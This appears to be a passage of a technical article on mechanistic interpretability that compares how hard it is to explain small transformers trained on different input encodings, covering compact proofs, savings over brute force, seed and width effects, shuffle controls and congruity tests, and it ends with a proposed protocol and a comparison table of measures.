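With compact proofs, the encoding affects how much compute it takes to check a proof, even before anyone looks at the trained weights. This is because the formulas for that compute depend on the vocabulary size v and the sequence length k. Gross and colleagues used the task of finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. One token per number gives v = 64 and k = 4, while writing each number as six binary digits gives v = 2 and k = 24. The task is the same under both encodings, and so is the number of possible inputs, 64⁴ = 2²⁴.

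| | Four number tokens (v = 64, k = 4) | 24 binary digits (v = 2, k = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ |
| Brute-force formula, vᵏ⁺¹kd with d = 32 | 2³⁷ | about 2³⁵ |
| Cubic formula, v³k² | 4,194,304 | 4,608 |

These formulas give growth rates, and the real operation counts for the token networks were higher. A reader comparing the two columns would still conclude that the cubic proof takes about 900 times less computation in binary.

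That conclusion is wrong, because the cubic proof doesn't work for binary inputs. The proof relies on sequences that contain only the largest token, the last token and one other. The largest token is the answer when each token is a whole number, but when each token is a binary digit, the largest is 1 in every input except all zeros, so knowing it barely narrows down the answer.

Assuming the least favourable order, which weakens the proof only slightly for number tokens, doesn't work here either, because the answer depends on the order of the digits. In binary, the inputs 32, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0 each contain a single 1, but the right answers are 32 and 1. A proof that ignored the order of the digits could guarantee the right answer only when all orders have the same answer. This happens when every digit is 0, or when at most three digits are 0, so that at least one of the four numbers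 must be 63. Only 2,326 of the 16.8 million inputs meet either condition, so the proof could guarantee an accuracy of at most 0.014%.

The brute-force formula also needs correcting, because it uses v for both the number of possible tokens and the number of possible answers. A network that reads binary digits has two possible tokens but still has 64 possible answers. After this correction, brute force takes six times as long for the binary network as for the token network, because the binary network's inputs are six times as long.

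A valid short proof for the binary network would need a new argument about how the network combines six digits into a number, probably in an MLP layer, which the original networks don't have. The difference in proof length would then depend partly on how much progress researchers have made with proofs about MLP layers.

### Measuring how much a proof saves

A better score divides the cost of brute force on a network by the cost of the proof for the same network:

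saving = brute-force operations / proof operations.

For the four-token networks, the cubic proof has a saving of 2⁴⁷/2²⁵ = 2²², or about four million. Wu and colleagues had already reported the speed of their permutation proofs relative to brute force.

Savings can be meaningfully compared only between networks with the same set of possible inputs. When Gross and colleagues applied the cubic proof to sequences of ten numbers with a vocabulary of 64, the saving was 2⁵⁸. For sequences of 20 numbers it was 2¹⁴⁸/2²⁹ = 2¹¹⁹, although the networks did the same kind of task. Doubling the vocabulary to 128 for sequences of ten raised the saving to 2⁶⁵, even though the proved accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.2%. Two encodings of one task have the same number of inputs, which removes most of this problem.

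The saving still depends partly on the encoding, because a longer encoding makes brute force slower. If the binary network and the token network had equally fast proofs, the binary network's saving would be six times as large. This factor of six hardly matters when the savings are in the millions, but it would decide the ranking on a small task where the best proof is only three times faster than brute force.

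Dividing the number of operations in the proof by the number of weights avoids this dependence on brute force. Yip and colleagues regard a proof whose operations grow in proportion to the number of weights as the theoretical limit, since a proof that depends on all the weights has to read each one at least once. By this measure there is still a lot of room for shorter proofs, because the four-token networks have 8,320 weights and the cubic proof uses roughly 4,000 operations per weight, while the sub-cubic proof uses roughly 250.

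However, this score improves when a network has useless weights. Adding 1,000 zero weights would lower the number of operations per weight while barely lengthening the proof. The score is also better for encodings with large embedding tables. The input and output tables make up about half of the weights in the four-token networks, and a binary network would need an input table of only 64 weights instead of 2,048.

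The saving over brute force is the better main score because it compares a proof with one that requires no understanding. Operations per weight is a useful second score because it shows how much further a proof could shrink. If the two scores rank the networks differently, the cause is probably the size of the inputs or of the network. Either score should be reported with the tightness of the bound.

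### Width, accuracy, seeds and effort

The width of a network's internal vectors can affect how well an explanation fits, even when it has little effect on accuracy. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers, with widths from 2 to 128, to sort lists by swapping neighbours. They propose that the last row of attention scores puts the numbers in order, and the network then swaps the two neighbours whose scores differ most.

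On lists of six numbers, 99.2% of the networks wider than 16 were perfectly accurate, but the share of number pairs that the attention scores ordered correctly kept rising until a width of about 30, where it levelled off at 87% (random scores would get 50%). The narrower networks may have used an equally simple algorithm that nobody tested for. Either way, someone comparing a binary network of width 8 with a one-hot network of width 64 could easily mistake an effect of width for an effect of encoding. A learned linear layer can bring every encoding to the same width, and repeating the comparison at a second width would show whether the result depends on width.

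Unequal accuracy causes a similar problem. On lists of eight, only 37.4% of the networks wider than 16 were perfectly accurate. In the wider, accurate networks, the attention scores put 78% of pairs in the right order, compared with 57% in the less accurate ones. Averaging over all the networks would make the algorithm for longer lists look much less regular, mostly because many networks hadn't learned the task.

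Average accuracy on these lists was 74.3% after two million training steps and 90.7% after ten million, so it's better to train the networks on each encoding to the same accuracy than for the same number of steps. Researchers who exclude networks that still fail should report how many they excluded, since the seeds that succeed on a difficult encoding may be unusual.

Networks trained from different seeds can differ greatly even when the encoding is the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tried to align transformers trained from different seeds by reordering their attention heads and rotating their internal vectors. Aligning a network with itself left an error of about 10⁻¹⁰. Between seeds, the largest error was 0.49 to 0.58, and a finer search reduced it to 0.26 to 0.30. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreement is not the result of a poor search. The tiny error in self-alignment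 supports this, but the finer search removed almost half of the error between seeds, so a still better one might remove more.

Networks trained from different seeds may also learn different algorithms. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports two algorithms on a single task. If one takes five lines to describe and the other fifteen, an encoding that produces each half the time averages ten lines, even though none of its networks has a ten-line description. It is better to report every seed's score.

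Search effort is the hardest of these to equalise. Using the same software and the same number of runs helps, but the software may suit one encoding better. A researcher can also plot the size of the smallest explanation found so far against the effort spent, for each encoding. If the one-hot curve has been flat for the last hundred runs and the binary curve is still falling, it is too early to compare the two sizes.

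A ranking also applies to only one task at a time, even when another task is closely related. Finding the right descent set of a permutation and finding its left descent set are two such tasks. In the permutation 3 1 2 5 4, the right descent set contains the positions where the next entry is smaller, which are 1 and 4. The left descent set contains the numbers whose successor appears somewhere to their left, which are 2 and 4. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) points out that a network reading the entries in order can find right descents by subtracting neighbours, while left descents seem much harder. When the input was instead a permutation matrix, a grid with a single 1 in each row and column, networks learned both equally well. Because the difference in difficulty depended on the encoding, a ranking based only on right descents could be misleading about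 left descents.

### Shuffling the names of the numbers

A control experiment can show how much a network relies on the structure of its encoding. The researcher renames every input using one random reordering of the numbers 0 to 58, leaves the correct answers unchanged, and trains new networks on the renamed questions. For example, if 40 becomes 17 and 30 becomes 52, the network receives 40 + 30 as (17, 52), and the correct answer is still 11.

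The shuffle should make no difference to a one-hot network. All its input names are equally far apart and its embeddings start out random, so the shuffle only changes the order of the rows in a table. In binary, 40 is now encoded as 010001, and the digits no longer stand for 32, 16, 8 and so on, so a network can't add the inputs by carrying digits. It first has to learn which number each pattern stands for. The shuffle also destroys the order of the points in a circle encoding.

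If the shuffle makes the explanation of the binary network much longer, the original network probably relied on place values. If the length stays about the same, the original network probably treated each pattern as an arbitrary label. The shuffled binary networks may also fail to learn the task. That would show that the structure matters, but there would be no explanation to measure.

If the one-hot score changes by more than the usual difference between seeds, the problem is in the measurement. For example, an analyst who looks for waves in the embeddings in numerical order will no longer find them after the shuffle. Analysts should therefore be told the shuffle, and its description should not count toward the length of their explanation. Writing it down takes log₂ 59! ≈ 266 bits, about as many as the entire one-hot explanation in the earlier example.

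Some shuffles don't work as controls because they preserve addition. For example, 40 + 30 = 11 modulo 59, and doubling every number gives 21 + 1 = 22, which is also true. The network would still be learning ordinary addition, with its answers renamed. A random shuffle almost never preserves addition.

The researcher also has to keep the same shuffle for the whole training run. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd et al., 2026) trained transformers on symbols whose meanings were not fixed, so they had to work out how the symbols combine from the examples in their context. They learned to do this almost perfectly, but with mechanisms such as copying earlier answers and ruling out impossible ones. Reshuffling the symbols throughout training therefore creates a different task, so the researcher would learn little about the original networks.

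### Whether there is anything to rank

If two networks use the same algorithm, any difference between their scores must come from something else. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first explaining either one. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

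The test, called *congruity*, works as follows.

1. For each network, find parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Change or remove some of those parts to create two variants of each network. The variants should still have the original algorithm.
3. Compare internal vectors. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second network. Then do the same starting from the second network.
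4. Repeat this n times and count the number of checks, s, in which the sibling was at least as close. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an algorithm, the sibling should be closer in about half the checks in each direction, so s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If the sibling is always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If it is closer in 90% of the checks, the score is 0.2.

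Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Networks made from the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the counting programs, so the score also seems to reflect how closely related two algorithms are.

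They also compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, for which earlier work had found different circuits in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model.

To use the test across encodings, a researcher would have to run the two networks on matching inputs, such as 40 + 30 in one-hot form and in binary. Because the networks read different numbers of tokens, the researcher should take their vectors from a position both have, such as the one where they give the answer. If the score is about as high as it is between networks trained on the same encoding with different seeds, there may be little to rank except the step that reads the input. This could be true of the longest increasing subsequence, where Scullen and colleagues found similar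 internal computations across encodings.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the test measures how well a linear map can turn one set of vectors into the other. Like CKA, it would therefore give 0 to two idealised clock networks that use different frequencies. This problem was smaller in the calibration experiment, because its training method made the networks for each program match that program's intermediate steps. Independently trained networks have no such constraint, so the baseline again has to come from networks trained on a single encoding with different seeds.

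A high score can also be misleading. If the changes in step 2 are so large that siblings differ as much as unrelated networks, the test can't distinguish any two networks. Sun and Toneva also note that the choice of changes determines the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms.

### A protocol for comparing two encodings

The following steps combine these checks into one experiment. Nobody has yet tested the protocol as a whole.

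1. **Fix the task.** Use the same objects, right answers, output format and loss for both encodings. Write each encoder as a program that starts from the same description of the objects, and record its length.
2. **Train several seeds.** Train at least five networks per encoding, with the same architecture and width, until they reach the same accuracy and a similar loss. Record how many fail. Repeat at a second width.
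3. **Test for equivalence.** Measure congruity between seeds of the same encoding, then between encodings. If all the scores are high, report that the algorithms appear to be the same and compare only how the networks read their inputs. If seeds of the same encoding score low, ignore this test.
4. **Search equally hard.** Choose the tools, the language for explanations and the budget before looking at the networks. Keep going until doubling the effort shortens neither encoding's explanations by more than about 5%.
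5. **Draw a trade-off curve for each network.** Find the smallest explanation at several levels of faithfulness chosen in advance. For circuits, this means edges at each target loss. For proofs, it means the largest saving over brute force at each level of bound tightness.
6. **Compare the curves.** At each level, one encoding comes first only if all its seeds have smaller explanations than all the other's seeds. It wins overall only if this holds at every level, both with and without the cost of the encoder.
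7. **Run the controls.** Shuffle the names and check that the one-hot scores stay the same. Repeat the count in a second language, chosen to favour the losing encoding.

The number of seeds matters in step 6. If the encoding made no difference, complete separation at a given level would happen by chance in 2 out of 20 experiments with three seeds per encoding, but in 2 out of 252 with five.

Suppose that rough explanations, which account for 90% of the variance in the logits, take 150 to 190 bits for the binary networks and 230 to 280 for the one-hot networks. Suppose also that explanations accounting for 99% take 900 to 1,200 bits for the binary networks and 270 to 340 for the one-hot networks. The curves cross, so neither encoding ranks first at both levels of accuracy. Binary would be better for someone who wanted only a rough picture, but predicting the networks' rare mistakes would require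 the more accurate explanations, which are shorter for one-hot.

The strict rule will often give no winner, especially when results vary a lot between seeds. That seems acceptable, because a ranking that depends on one seed or one level of faithfulness is unlikely to replicate. A single number, such as the area under each curve, would always produce a winner, but it would also fix how many bits a given gain in accuracy is worth, and researchers don't agree on that.

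Proofs are convenient for step 5 because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, they assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Other measures need a separate test of faithfulness, such as causal scrubbing. The table compares all the measures against the requirements for a ranking.

| Measure | Same unit in both encodings? | Can it include the encoder? | Equal faithfulness | Differences between seeds | Effect of search effort |
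|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | Only with the same architecture and type of component | Yes, but a table of points counts as many edges | Fix a target loss | Six to ten directions in modular addition | More pruning can lower the count |
| Loss recovered | Yes, with the same baseline | No | Sets the threshold for other measures | Depends on the explanation | Any network can reach 100% |
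| Description length | Yes, in a fixed language | Yes, in bits | Fix the error or add bits for corrections | Not yet measured | Large, since an insight can save thousands of bits |
| Compressed weights | Yes, with the same program | Yes, but it is tiny next to the weights | Fix a target loss | Not yet measured | Small, but compression misses most patterns |
| Program lines | No, since one line can hide a large table | Only by adding lines to the program | Fix the match accuracy | Up to four programs from ten seeds | Small, but extraction can fail |
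| Proof cost | Only relative to brute force on the same inputs | Yes, in operations | Compare at equal bound tightness | Bounds from 0% to nearly 100% on permutations | Large, since better mathematics tightens bounds |
| Unexplained dimensionality | No, since it grows with the vocabulary | Yes, as free parameters | Needs a bound alongside it | Same for all seeds under one proof strategy | Large, since it depends on the proof |
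| Congruity | Yes, on matching inputs | No | Variants must keep the original behaviour | Low scores possible for the same algorithm | Small, but depends on which parts change |
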